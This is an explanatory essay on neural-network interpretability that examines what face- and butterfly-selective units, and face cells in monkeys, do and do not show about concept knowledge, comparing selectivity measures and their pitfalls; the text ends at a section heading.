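# Feature detectors that fire on faces: what activation evidence does and does not show about what a neural network knows

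## The 2012 face neuron and what was inferred from it

A face-selective unit in an artificial neural network gives a high output for pictures of faces and a low output for most other pictures. In the 1980s, neuroscientists described cells that respond in a similar way in the temporal cortex of macaque monkeys. In 2012, a team from Google and Stanford University reported a face-selective unit in a network trained on unlabeled video frames, and it became one of the best-known results of its period. People often cite units like this as evidence that a network has formed a concept of a face, or knows what a face is. But researchers observe only the unit's outputs on some collection of pictures. Machine learning, neuroscience and the philosophy of mind all bear on how far such outputs can support a claim about knowledge.

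### Units, weights and layers

An artificial neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. It starts from a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and each layer computes a new list from the one before. Each number in the new list comes from one unit, which many papers call a neuron. A unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the products and usually passes the sum through a simple function. The result is the unit's activation for that input, and the unit "fires" when its activation is high.

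Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, give a small example of how a unit's activation is calculated. The previous layer has activations of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the unit has weights of 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. The weighted sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606, or 0.666. The unit then applies the ReLU function, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its activation is 0.666. A neighbouring unit with weights of −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92 has a weighted sum of about −3.02 for the same inputs, so its activation is zero.

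A network's activations change with every input, while its weights stay fixed after training. Training starts with random weights, then repeatedly measures how far the network falls short of a stated objective and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the shortfall.

The weights in the example are the unit's input weights, which determine what makes it fire. Every unit also has output weights, which determine how it affects later parts of the network. Suppose the unit with activation 0.666 feeds two units in the next layer, one through a weight of 2 and the other through a weight of 0. The first receives 1.33 from it, while the second receives nothing, however strongly the unit fires. Someone who recorded only the unit's activations could not tell these two connections apart, and would see the same activations if both weights were zero.

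In present-day language models, a unit's input vectors determine when it fires, and the unit adds its output vector, scaled by the activation, to the model's running state (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026, *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*). The input and output vectors are separate lists of numbers, and a description of one side can miss the other. For example, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a unit that adds the name "John" both for a password-cracking tool and for the author of a Gospel, but an automated description of when that unit activates does not mention John.

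Networks also differ in what training rewards. A classifier learns from labelled examples, and its last layer has one unit for each category. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) focuses on AlexNet, an image classifier with 1,000 such units. If "face" were one of the categories, training would push its unit to fire on faces, so it would be unsurprising if the unit did.

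An autoencoder learns without labels. The textbook chapter *Autoencoders* defines it as a network trained to copy its input to its output through an internal code. An encoder turns the input into the code, and a decoder rebuilds the input from it. Perfect copying would be of little use, so designers restrict the code, for instance by making it small or penalizing activity. The network can then rebuild its input only approximately, and does best on inputs that resemble its training data. The resulting code may or may not match human categories. MIT's course notes *Representation Learning (Autoencoders)* suggest that a compact code for handwritten digits might consist of the digit's identity, its rotation and the thickness of the stroke, but training may not produce that code. Labels explain why a classifier's output unit fires on faces, so a unit that does the same in an autoencoder needs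 a different explanation.

### The network and its training

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, asked whether a network could learn a face detector from unlabelled pictures alone. Here and below, a face detector is a unit whose activation separates faces from non-faces well by some stated measure; the term implies nothing about what the network does with the activation. Their question was motivated partly by the "grandmother neuron", a conjectured brain cell that responds to a single category or even a single person. They reasoned that if unlabelled data could produce such specificity, a baby could, at least in principle, learn to group faces together simply by seeing many of them, without guidance or reward.

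The team trained the network on one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos, in colour at 200 by 200 pixels. They ran the face detector from OpenCV, a computer-vision library, on 100,000 small patches sampled from the frames, and it marked fewer than 3% as faces.

The network had nine layers, grouped into three stages of the same design. The first layer of each stage consists of filter units, each of which computes a weighted sum over a small region of the stage's input. The second layer consists of pooling units, each of which outputs the square root of the sum of the squares of a small neighbourhood of filter units. A pooling unit therefore responds in much the same way whichever of its filter units is active, which gives it some tolerance to small shifts and distortions. The third layer normalises the activations by subtracting the local average and dividing by the local level of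 activity. The network had about a billion adjustable weights, more than ten times as many as other large networks of the day, and took three days to train on 1,000 machines.

Each stage has the following cost for a single picture, and training minimised the total over all pictures and all three stages:

$$C(x)=\|x-W_2z\|^2+\lambda\,(p_1+\dots+p_k),\quad\text{where } z=W_1^{T}x \text{ and } p_j=\sqrt{H_jz^2+\epsilon}$$

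$x$ is the stage's input for the picture. The encoding weights $W_1$ turn it into the filter activations $z$, and the decoding weights $W_2$ turn those back into an approximation of $x$. The first term is the squared error of that reconstruction. The second term adds up the activations $p_j$ of the $k$ pooling units, where $H_j$ holds the fixed weights of pooling unit $j$, $z^2$ is the list of squared filter activations, and $\epsilon$ is a constant. This second term is lowest when few pooling units are active at once, a property called sparsity. The number $\lambda$, which the team set to 0.1, determines how much weight sparsity gets relative to accurate reconstruction. Nothing in the formula refers to faces or any other category.

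### What the tests found

The test set of 37,000 pictures combined 13,026 face photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild with 23,974 random pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs of objects. For every unit in the trained network, the team found the highest and lowest activation and placed 20 evenly spaced thresholds between them. They classified a picture as a face if the unit's activation was above the threshold, and kept the threshold that gave the most correct answers. The best unit, in the highest layer, classified 81.7% of the pictures correctly.

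Always answering "no face" would score 64.8% on this set, because most of the pictures show no face. That strategy would get 13,026 pictures wrong, while the unit got roughly 6,800 wrong, about half as many. Le and colleagues ran the same search on several simpler alternatives, and repeated the exercise for human bodies and cat faces.

| Percentage of test pictures classified correctly | Faces | Human bodies | Cat faces |
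|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 64.8 | 64.8 | 64.8 |
| Best unit in the same network before training | 67.0 | 66.5 | 66.0 |
| Best unit in a one-layer network | 71.0 | 67.2 | 67.1 |
| Best of 100,000 linear filters | 74.0 | 68.1 | 67.8 |
| Best unit, trained without the normalising layers | 78.5 | 71.8 | 69.3 |
| Best unit in the full trained network | 81.7 | 76.7 | 74.8 |

The team chose the best unit and its threshold using the same pictures on which they scored it, and in a search over so many units, some will do well by luck. The untrained network, which had the same architecture but random weights, is a control for this. Its best unit reached only 67.0% in the same search. Luck and architecture together explain about two of the seventeen points by which the face unit beat always answering "no".

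The comparison with linear filters makes the face unit's score less impressive. Each filter is a patch of raw pixels cut at random from the training pictures, and its "activation" is the similarity between that patch and a test picture. The best filter scored 74%, so on this test simple template matching achieves more than half of the face unit's gain over always answering "no".

Another control changed the training data. The team used the OpenCV detector to remove every training picture in which it found a face, and trained again. The best unit then scored 72.5%, close to the linear filters. Exposure to faces evidently mattered, since the loss is about nine points. Yet a unit in a network that had trained on few faces or none still beat the constant "no" by nearly eight points, and must have done so with features that faces share with other things. (Few or none, because automatic detectors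 miss some faces.)

Besides reporting the scores, the team visualised what activated the unit in two ways. They displayed the 48 test pictures that activated it most strongly, and they searched for the input that would activate it most, adjusting a picture step by step while holding its overall magnitude fixed. Feucht and Bau trace this search technique to work by Dumitru Erhan in 2009. The search produced a blurred but recognisable face. Gale and colleagues, citing this network as an example, write that researchers have based claims about grandmother cells partly on how readable such images are.

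The top 48 pictures are weaker evidence than they look, because they are about a tenth of one percent of the test set and don't show how the neuron responded to the rest. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) collected the pictures that most strongly activated single units in a digit classifier and in AlexNet, and did the same for random directions, which are random weighted combinations of all the units in a layer. The pictures for a random direction had as much in common with one another as the pictures for a single unit. Szegedy and colleagues did not report this comparison for the YouTube network, but it shows that a unit isn't necessarily special because its top pictures have something in common.

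Le and colleagues also tested whether the unit's response survived changes in how a face appears. They scaled and shifted 10 face pictures, used 10 other sequences of a head turning away from the camera, and plotted the unit's average activation against the size of the change. The response was robust to these changes. Tolerance to a turning head is hard to build in by hand, and it is perhaps the best sign in the paper that the unit had learned more than a fixed template. But the samples were small, and the team did not apply the same changes to non-face objects.

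The network's tolerance of some changes to an image did not extend to all changes. Szegedy and colleagues trained a simple car classifier on the last-layer activations of the same YouTube network, then found barely visible changes to car pictures that made the classifier miss cars it had previously recognised. The experiment used cars and the whole layer, so it did not measure the face unit's own weaknesses.

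For the cat and body units, the team built test sets with the same ratio of positives to negatives as the face test. The cat unit scored 74.8% and the body unit 76.7%, both well above the linear filters. The body test has one advantage over the face test because its positive and negative pictures came from a single collection of street scenes made for pedestrian detection.

Le and colleagues did not switch off the face unit or trace what depended on it. After the training on YouTube there was little to trace, because the unit was in the highest layer and no later layer received its activation. The closest they came to testing whether the unit was used was a separate experiment on object recognition. They took a network trained in the same way on YouTube and ImageNet pictures, added a classifier for each of about 22,000 object categories on top of its highest layer, and then adjusted all the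 weights with labelled data. It reached 15.8% accuracy, compared with 13.6% for the same design started from random weights and 9.3% for the best earlier result. The unlabelled training therefore helped classification. But the gain came from a billion weights together, and they did not check whether any category depended on a face unit, or whether such a unit still preferred faces after the retraining.

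### From a responsive unit to a network that knows

From the two visualisations, Le and colleagues concluded that the results "confirm that the tested neuron indeed learns the concept of faces". They used the same language for cat faces and human bodies. The public account went a little further, and moved from faces to cats. Dean and Ng (2012) wrote in Google's announcement, *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I*, that the network had by itself "discovered" what a cat looked like. Dean put it more strongly in a news story carried by the Taipei Times (2012): "It basically invented the concept of a cat." Ng was more guarded in the same story, at least about the brain, and called the comparison between the network's parameters and synapses "loose and frankly awful".

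The 2012 paper received an honourable mention in the International Conference on Machine Learning's *Test of Time Award* (2022), which recognises influential work from ten years before. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites it among the early studies that found units closely aligned with recognisable concepts. The 2026 study, which examines a language model, also traces how later units use a unit's output, which the 2012 study did not do. Researchers still commonly describe activations in mental terms. For example, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces the activations of the company's language model, Claude, as numbers that "encode Claude's thoughts".

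To get from an accuracy of 81.7% to a network that knows what a face is, one needs at least five premises:

1. The unit responds more strongly to faces than to other things. The accuracy score bears directly on this, although accuracy at the best threshold is only one measure of selectivity and other measures can give a very different picture of the same unit.
2. It responds to faces, and not to something that accompanies them. Every face in the test came from one collection and every other picture from another, so a difference in framing or background between the two collections could have raised the score.
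3. The response reflects something the network learned about faces. The loss of nine points without faces in the training data supports this. The rival explanation is that an objective which rewards cheap reconstruction produced a unit that merely compresses a common pattern in the frames.
4. The rest of the network uses the unit's activation as a face signal. The 2012 experiments supply no evidence for this, since they recorded activations and never intervened on them.
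5. A network that uses such a signal knows what a face is. This is a claim about what knowledge requires, and no measurement on the unit could establish it without an argument from philosophy.

The unit's stronger response to faces does not entail any of the later claims in the argument. The word "concept" in the 2012 paper combines all of these claims. The sections below test the premises in turn, beginning with how selective a unit must be to count as a face detector.

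## Selectivity: when a unit counts as a face detector

Le and colleagues scored their face unit by accuracy, but studies of single units have used many other measures, and the same unit can score almost perfectly on one and poorly on another. Gale and colleagues showed this by applying several measures to the same units in AlexNet. They analysed about 5,200 units from its last three hidden layers, using activations for the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that AlexNet classified correctly.

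### A butterfly unit with good and bad scores

Their main example is fc6.1199, which is unit 1199 in a layer called fc6. It responds most to monarch butterflies, one of AlexNet's 1,000 categories, with 1,241 photographs in the set. Once someone picks a threshold, the unit's performance comes down to four counts. With the threshold just below the 60 strongest activations, they are:

| | Monarch butterfly | Anything else |
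|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 59 (hits) | 1 (false alarm) |
| Below the threshold | 1,182 (misses) | 720,294 (correct rejections) |

**Precision** is the share of pictures above the threshold that belong to the category:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits}+\text{false alarms}}=\frac{59}{60}\approx 0.98$$

The choice of 60 pictures comes from *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014). Zhou and colleagues showed online workers the 60 images that most activated a unit, cut down to the regions that drove the response. The workers named a common theme and marked the images that did not fit it. When Zhou and colleagues sorted units by the kind of thing they respond to, they kept only those with a precision above 75%, about 60% of the units in each layer. Gale and colleagues used ImageNet's own labels instead of workers' judgements, and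 by the 75% standard, fc6.1199 is a monarch butterfly detector.

But precision among the top 60 doesn't account for pictures below the threshold. **Recall** is the share of the category above the threshold, and here it is 59/1,241, or about 0.05. Butterflies appear across the unit's whole range of activations, and 72 of them produce an activation of exactly zero.

**Recall at perfect precision** removes the arbitrary number 60. It sets the threshold at the strongest activation that any picture outside the category produces, and gives the share of the category above it. If $a(x)$ is the activation for picture $x$ and $A$ is the category, then

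$$\text{recall at perfect precision}=\frac{\text{number of } x \text{ in } A \text{ with } a(x)>\max_{y\notin A}a(y)}{\text{number of pictures in } A}$$

A score of 1 means every member of the category activates the unit more than anything else does, which is a strict version of the grandmother neuron. Gale and colleagues found no such unit. The highest score in AlexNet was 0.08, for a different monarch unit with a top-60 precision of 0.97. The measure can be too strict, since a single mislabelled photograph with a high activation can bring a good unit's score close to zero. Allowing 5% false alarms deals with that problem, but the scores stayed low.

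**Class-conditional mean selectivity** compares averages. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted it from indices that neuroscientists use for brain cells. With $\mu_A$ as the mean activation for the category and $\mu_{\neg A}$ as the mean for everything else,

$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_A-\mu_{\neg A}}{\mu_A+\mu_{\neg A}}$$

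The score for fc6.1199 is 0.92. The unit's mean activation for butterflies is 39.2, so its mean for all other photographs must be about 1.6. This mean is low largely because the unit's activation is zero for more than four fifths of all the photographs. High scores on this measure are common. Of the 2,239 units that Gale and colleagues analysed in the layer after fc6, 1,487 scored above 0.9, while only 14 had a precision above 0.9.

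Averages hide how much activations vary within each group. Suppose a unit gives 10 for one face in ten and 0 for all other faces and every non-face picture. Its selectivity is 1, the maximum, although it misses 90% of faces. Another unit that gives 1.1 for every face and 1.0 for everything else separates the two groups perfectly but scores only 0.05. The formula also only works if activations are never negative. The 2012 face unit tended to give positive values for faces and negative values for other pictures, so the two means in the denominator could cancel out and make the score meaningless.

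**Informedness** takes account of both kinds of error. Specificity is the share of pictures outside the category that stay below the threshold, and

$$\text{informedness}=\text{recall}+\text{specificity}-1$$

A unit that responds at random scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. Gale and colleagues used the threshold that gave each unit its highest score, and fc6.1199 reached 0.82 for butterflies. The score doesn't account for how rare the category is. For instance, a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.92 would give 0.82. About 1,117 butterflies and 57,600 other photographs would then lie above the threshold, so about 98% of the pictures that made the unit fire would not be butterflies.

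Gale and colleagues report a "false alarm rate" above 99% for this unit, and at least 96% for every unit they analysed. Their figure is the share of non-butterflies among the pictures that make the unit fire. The term usually means the share of all non-butterfly pictures that make the unit fire, but a rate of 99% in that sense would make informedness negative. The reported figure is consistent with counting every picture that activates the unit at all, but it looks slightly too high for the best threshold, where the unit's other scores allow at most about 98.7%.

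### Overlap with labelled regions

A unit in a convolutional layer, which applies the same filters all over a picture, produces a map with one activation for each location. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used these maps to test where a unit responds as well as whether it does. They combined several image collections in which most pictures have labels for individual pixels, covering 1,197 concepts such as objects, parts, materials and colours. For each unit they found the activation that only 0.5% of all locations exceed, and marked the locations above it. They then scored the unit $k$ against each concept $c$ by intersection over union:

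$$\text{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

$M_k(x)$ is the area that the unit marks in picture $x$, and $L_c(x)$ is the area that carries the concept's label. The score is the total overlap between these areas across the dataset, divided by the total area that either covers. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector for a concept if the score was above 0.04.

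*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises this cut-off as surprisingly low and unexplained. When the unit's area and the concept's area are the same size, a score of 0.04 means they share about 8% of their pixels. If we count whole pictures instead of pixels, the butterfly unit's overlap at the top-60 threshold is 59/1,242, or 0.048, so it would pass even though it misses 95% of butterflies.

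A low cut-off has some justification, though. Since a unit can mark only 0.5% of locations, its score on a concept that covers 5% of the pixels can't exceed 0.1, even if every marked location falls inside the concept. A unit that marked locations at random would score only about 0.0025 on a concept that covers 0.5% of the pixels. A score of 0.04 is therefore good evidence that a unit is associated with a concept, though not that it detects the concept reliably. Bau and colleagues mainly wanted to compare networks, and they report that the networks ranked in the same order when they changed the cut-off. They also note that a unit will get a low score if it responds to something their labels don't cover.

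Gale and colleagues used ImageNet photographs to test the units with the highest overlap scores for "bus" in three networks. In all three, buses gave higher activations on average than other pictures, but the top-60 precision, the share of the 60 most strongly activating pictures that came from a bus category, was 0, 0.27 and 0.53. The overlap scores and precision may disagree partly because they were measured on different pictures, and partly because ImageNet gives each photograph a single label, so a bus in the background can go unlabeled.

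Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 of these measures by corrupting the labels. One test deleted half of a concept's labels at random, which made the concept too narrow for the unit. The other added as many false labels as there were true ones, which made it too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both tests.

Precision among the most active inputs never fell when the concept became too broad. The paper calls this measure "recall" because it treats the unit's activity as the thing to predict. If a unit fires only for pets, for example, every picture that activates it shows an animal, so it also gets a perfect score as an animal detector. Accuracy, the measure in the 2012 study, failed both tests. When a concept is rare, most inputs neither contain it nor activate the unit, and these easy cases dominate the score. A measure that appears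 to be informedness on another scale often failed to penalise concepts that were too narrow. Intersection over union, the formula in Network Dissection, passed both tests, as did ordinary correlation and three other measures. The doubts about Network Dissection's use of the formula concern the cut-off.

### The 2012 face unit when faces are rare

The butterfly example shows that a unit's alarms can be mostly false even when its error rates are low. The same arithmetic applies to the 2012 face unit. If $r$ is its recall, $s$ its specificity and $b$ the share of pictures that show a face (the base rate), then Bayes' theorem gives the chance that a picture which makes the unit fire really shows a face:

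$$P(\text{face}\mid\text{fires})=\frac{r\,b}{r\,b+(1-s)(1-b)}$$

Le and colleagues give an overall accuracy of 81.7%, but not separate rates for faces and other pictures. Suppose the unit was right 81.7% of the time on both. In their test set, where 35% of the pictures were faces, about 71% of the pictures it fired on would be faces. Now take 1,000 pictures of which only 30 show a face, close to the upper limit of 3% that the team estimated for patches of the training frames. The unit would fire on about 25 of the 30 faces and about 178 of the 970 other pictures, so only about 12% of the pictures it fired on would be faces. Always answering "no face" would be correct for 97% of these pictures, compared with about 82% for the unit.

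The 12% depends heavily on the assumption of equal rates. A unit that caught every face could reach the same test accuracy while being right on only 72% of the other pictures. At a base rate of 3%, about 10% of the pictures it fired on would then be faces. If the unit caught only half of the faces, it would need to be right on 99% of the other pictures, and 59% of the pictures it fired on would be faces. Accuracy on a test set rich in faces is little help in telling which of these is closer to the truth. The plot of activations in the 2012 paper doesn't help either, because the team rebalanced the pictures to equal numbers of faces and non-faces before drawing it, which makes false alarms look even rarer.

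### What the strongest examples leave out

Many claims about units rest on weaker evidence than a selectivity score. Researchers collect the inputs that activate a unit most, look for a common theme, and name the unit after it. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn that this practice encourages people to assume that a few examples represent everything the unit does, and makes it easy to pick favourable cases, even unintentionally.

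The 2012 team picked their unit and threshold on the test pictures. Zhou and colleagues also used the same images twice, since workers named each theme from 60 images and then scored it on those same images. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend separate datasets for proposing a concept and for testing it. Luck can't explain a case like fc6.1199, where 59 of the top 60 pictures come from a category that makes up 0.17% of the set. Reusing images is riskier when scores are modest, or when the best of several thousand units is treated as typical.

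The strongest examples also leave out the middle of a unit's range. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much this matters in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They set each unit to zero in turn and recorded how the network's loss and accuracy changed on every picture. On average, the 0.2% of pictures that activated a unit most accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect. Strong activations therefore matter more than weak ones, but the top 10% of pictures accounted for less than a third of the effect.

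A unit can also respond to quite different things in its middle range than at its highest activations. One unit in ResNet-50 responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Someone who looked only at the pictures that activate it most would call it a snow detector. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) also found that different activation ranges led to different explanations of the same unit.

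A third problem is that the strongest examples depend on the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, a Google language model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers. They looked at the ten sentences from each collection that activated a unit most. For unit 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with dates and described events such as an air battle in 1940. In a collection of novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. Each set alone suggests a clear meaning for the unit, but the three meanings have nothing in common.

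To see how general this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without telling them whether a set was random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that activated a unit most and in 14% of the random sets. Units averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Patterns also appeared in 82% of the sets for random weighted combinations of units, about as often as for single units.

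Their explanation is that BERT gives similar sentences similar numbers, so the sentences form clusters, and the four collections occupy largely separate regions. The sentences that score highest on any unit tend to come from the edge of a collection's region, where neighbours resemble one another whatever the unit does. The annotators also saw a pattern in some of the random sets, so part of the effect comes from the annotators themselves.

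Bolukbasi and colleagues did find some consistent meaning when they checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily with a unit's activation. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of unit-word pairs showed such a trend. Only 1.9% showed it in all four collections, but that is still far more than chance would produce.

Szegedy and colleagues had found much the same with random directions in AlexNet. Bau and colleagues got a different result with their overlap score. When they replaced the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer with random combinations that preserved all the layer's information, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Single units do seem to be special in that layer, but showing this required comparing them with labels across a whole dataset.

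The BERT experiment is relevant to the 2012 network because Le and colleagues took their top 48 pictures from one mixture of two collections, and a different mixture could have put other things at the top. A more direct check is to make new examples and see whether the unit responds. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, did this with the code elements of a sparse autoencoder trained to reconstruct a language model's activations. They gave another language model 15 texts that activated an element and had it write ten similar ones.

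Of 1,347 elements that looked easy to interpret, 82 (about 6%) fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Like the butterfly unit, these 82 had convincing top examples but poor recall. Human raters judged 79% of the new texts that failed to activate an element indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it. Average recall was lower in larger autoencoders.

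### A weak detector can still be a useful signal

fc6.1199 and the 2012 face unit may still be informative despite these results. Most of the measures above treat a unit as if it had to decide alone, with a single threshold, but a network has thousands of units, and the next layer receives their graded activations. Morcos and colleagues point out that a unit with a little information about every category would score low on their selectivity index, and Bau and colleagues say that a concept often corresponds to a combination of units.

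Units that are poor face detectors individually could form a good one together. The face unit has a recall and specificity of 81.7%, and the base rate of faces is 3%. When the unit fires, the odds that the picture shows a face go up by a factor of 0.817/0.183, or about 4.5, which brings the probability to 12%. If a second unit of the same quality also fires, and its errors are independent of the first one's, the probability rises to 38%. With three such units it is 73%, and with four it is 92%. Units in the same network probably share many of their errors, so the real gain would be smaller.

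The strength of the activation also carries information. For the butterfly unit, a weak response is little evidence of a butterfly because so many other pictures produce one, but a response among the top 60 is almost conclusive. A later layer could use both weak and strong responses, and a measure with one threshold would miss the difference between them.

Whether such a unit counts as a detector depends partly on the definition. Gale and colleagues found no units in AlexNet that responded more to every member of a category than to anything else, but they found several with a precision of at least 75% among their top 60 pictures. The reported accuracy of the 2012 face unit implies an informedness between 0.48 and 0.72 at the threshold its researchers used. This is below the butterfly unit's 0.82, although the categories and test pictures differ. By this measure, the 2012 unit is a moderately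 good face detector, as long as "face" correctly describes what distinguished those test pictures from the others.

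## Faces, or visual features that faces share

A unit that responds to most faces and few other things may be detecting a visual feature that faces share, rather than faces themselves. Most faces are roundish, have two dark spots side by side above a dark bar, come in a limited range of colours and sit on top of a body. Suppose 90% of the faces in a test set contain such a pair of dark spots, and 5% of the other pictures do. A unit that fires for any pair of dark spots, including one on a power socket, would have an informedness of 0.85, slightly above that of the butterfly unit in AlexNet.

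Bardon, in *Face Neurons Encode More Than Just Faces*, illustrates the difference with an imaginary "tennis neuron". If the neuron responded to the category, it would fire for a tennis racket as well as a tennis ball, although they look nothing alike. It would not fire for a lemon, which looks rather like the ball. A similar test of a face unit needs faces that look unusual and objects that look like faces, and ordinary test sets contain few of either.

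### Colour, roundness and context

Neuroscientists have tested several of these explanations on face cells in macaques. Colour is the easiest to rule out. *Color Tuning of Face-Selective Neurons in Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex* identified 173 face cells, using the criterion that each respond at least twice as strongly to faces as to bodies and fruit. The pictures were greyscale, so skin colour can't account for that difference.

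Face cells also respond moderately to clocks and round fruit, which makes roundness a more plausible explanation. But *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization* (Lappe, Bognár and colleagues, 2024) reports that Vinken and colleagues (2023) found that simple shape properties such as roundness explain only a small part of the variation in the cells' responses.

Context affects how face-selective cells respond. *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* reports recordings from two face-selective regions in two macaques that were shown complex natural scenes. The cells responded to faces, but also to places where a body indicated a face should be, even when something else was there. A test that always shows faces on bodies would miss this. The result also counts against the idea that the cells simply match a template of facial features, because they responded to parts of the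 picture that had no such features.

### Illusory faces, whole and scrambled

People see faces in some objects, an illusion called pareidolia. Pictures of these objects have the layout of a face without its real parts. Sharma, Vinken and colleagues (2024), in *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, showed eight macaques 100 of these pictures and 100 pictures of the same kinds of object without an illusory face. They recorded from sites in the central and anterior parts of the inferotemporal cortex, where face cells are found. The recording at each site could include signals from several neurons.

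The study measured selectivity with d′ ("d-prime"), the difference between a site's average responses to two sets of pictures, in units of standard deviation. It counted a site as face-selective if its d′ for real faces against objects was above 1. For illusory faces against the matching objects, these sites had an average d′ of 0.30 in the central region and 0.53 in the anterior region. Sites that were more selective for real faces also tended to be more selective for illusory ones, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.61 in the two regions respectively.

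To check whether this shows that the sites detect the layout of a face, Sharma and colleagues cut each picture into quarters and shuffled them. Shuffling lowered people's average rating of how easily they could see a face from 7.2 to 1.8 on a scale from 0 to 10. The neural sites lost less of their selectivity, keeping 37% of their original d′ in the central region and 57% in the anterior one on the pictures that people had rated. The comparable figure for human ratings was 15% among people who said they never mentally put the pieces back together.

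Shown one at a time, the quarters containing the "eyes" of the illusory face produced 75% of the full d′ in the central region and 78% in the anterior region, but only about 15% in human ratings. On their own, these quarters show ordinary object parts, such as the holes in a belt. Layout may still contribute a little, since scrambling reduced selectivity in the central region more at face-selective sites than at others. The anterior region showed no such difference.

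Sharma and colleagues also found that responses to plain objects could predict this selectivity. For each of 266 sites, they fitted a weighted sum of the activations in an object-classification network to the site's responses, using only pictures with no real or illusory face. The fitted models' predictions of each site's selectivity for illusory faces correlated with the measured values at 0.71 in the central region and 0.76 in the anterior one. Vinken and colleagues had already found that models fitted only to responses to non-faces predicted how face cells respond to real faces.

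If a cell responded to faces only after some earlier step had classified the picture as a face, we should learn little about its response to faces from its responses to chairs and clocks. The success of these models therefore suggests that the cell responds to features that many objects have to some degree and faces have to a high degree. This evidence is weakened by the fact that the classification network's training pictures included some faces, so some of its features may already be tuned to faces, and a model fitted to objects could still use them.

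Recordings from people give this account less support. In *The neural basis of face pareidolia with human intracerebral recordings*, 753 electrode contacts in 44 people responded differently to faces and objects. Only 162 of them (21.5%) also distinguished face-like objects from other objects. The rest may have responded to face-like objects too weakly to pass the statistical threshold, but at most contacts illusory faces were clearly much less effective than real ones.

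### Pictures evolved to drive face cells

Researchers choose illusory faces because people see faces in them, so these pictures can't reveal features that people would never associate with faces. Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, instead used the cells' responses to search for pictures. Their algorithm, XDream, starts with noise. An image generator produces a set of pictures, a monkey views them while electrodes record a cell's firing rate, and the algorithm keeps the pictures that produce the highest rates and varies them for the next round.

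The team selected face cells with the same kind of index that Morcos and colleagues used for artificial units. They required a score above 0.5, which means that a cell responds more than three times as strongly to faces as to objects. They analysed 39 pictures evolved from face cells and 47 evolved from cells that responded more to objects. The pictures from face cells drove those cells about as strongly as photographs of faces did. One evolved picture produced 64 spikes per second above the background rate, compared with 26 for human faces, 18 for monkey faces and −4 for objects.

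The researchers then showed the pictures to people online, without telling them the hypothesis or defining "face".

| Picture | Answered "yes" to "Is there a face in this image?" | Average "faceness" rating, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | 94% | 4.9 |
| Face photographs redrawn by the image generator | 84% | 3.1 |
| Evolved from face cells | 19% | 1.6 |
| Evolved from other cells | 11% | 1.4 |
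| Photographs of objects | 5% | 1.2 |

The redrawn photographs, which serve as a control, show that the generator can produce recognisable faces, so its blurry style alone doesn't explain the low ratings of the evolved pictures.

The cells belonged to monkeys and the raters were human, so a macaque might have seen a face in the evolved pictures. When people described the pictures from face cells in one word, the most common answer was "monkey", at 14%, compared with 3% for pictures from other cells. However, people gave photographs of monkey faces ratings of at least 3, compared with 1.6 for the evolved pictures, so the evolved pictures were not simply good portraits of monkeys.

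Another objection is that an optimiser may find a strange input that fools even a good detector, much as Szegedy and colleagues fooled their car classifier. Using natural pictures that ranged from plain objects to real faces, Bardon and colleagues found that face cells fired faster for pictures that people rated as more face-like, with an average correlation of 0.44. Among illusory faces alone, Sharma and colleagues found that such ratings explained no more than about 2% of the variation in a site's response.

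The evolved pictures show that a face cell can respond at full strength to something that people don't see as a face. They don't settle whether the cell is mistaking the picture for a face or correctly responding to some other feature. That depends on what determines the content of a signal. Bardon and colleagues allow that the cells may serve to detect faces, and say that testing this would require interfering with the cells.

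Le and colleagues did not compare the blurred face they produced for their unit in 2012 with pictures optimised for other units. That comparison matters because people see some faces even in pictures optimised for cells that respond more to objects. In another of Bardon and colleagues' tests, people chose the best label for a picture from five options. When "face" was an option, they chose it 44% of the time for pictures from face cells and 27% of the time for pictures from other cells, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

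### A code that changes after 100 milliseconds

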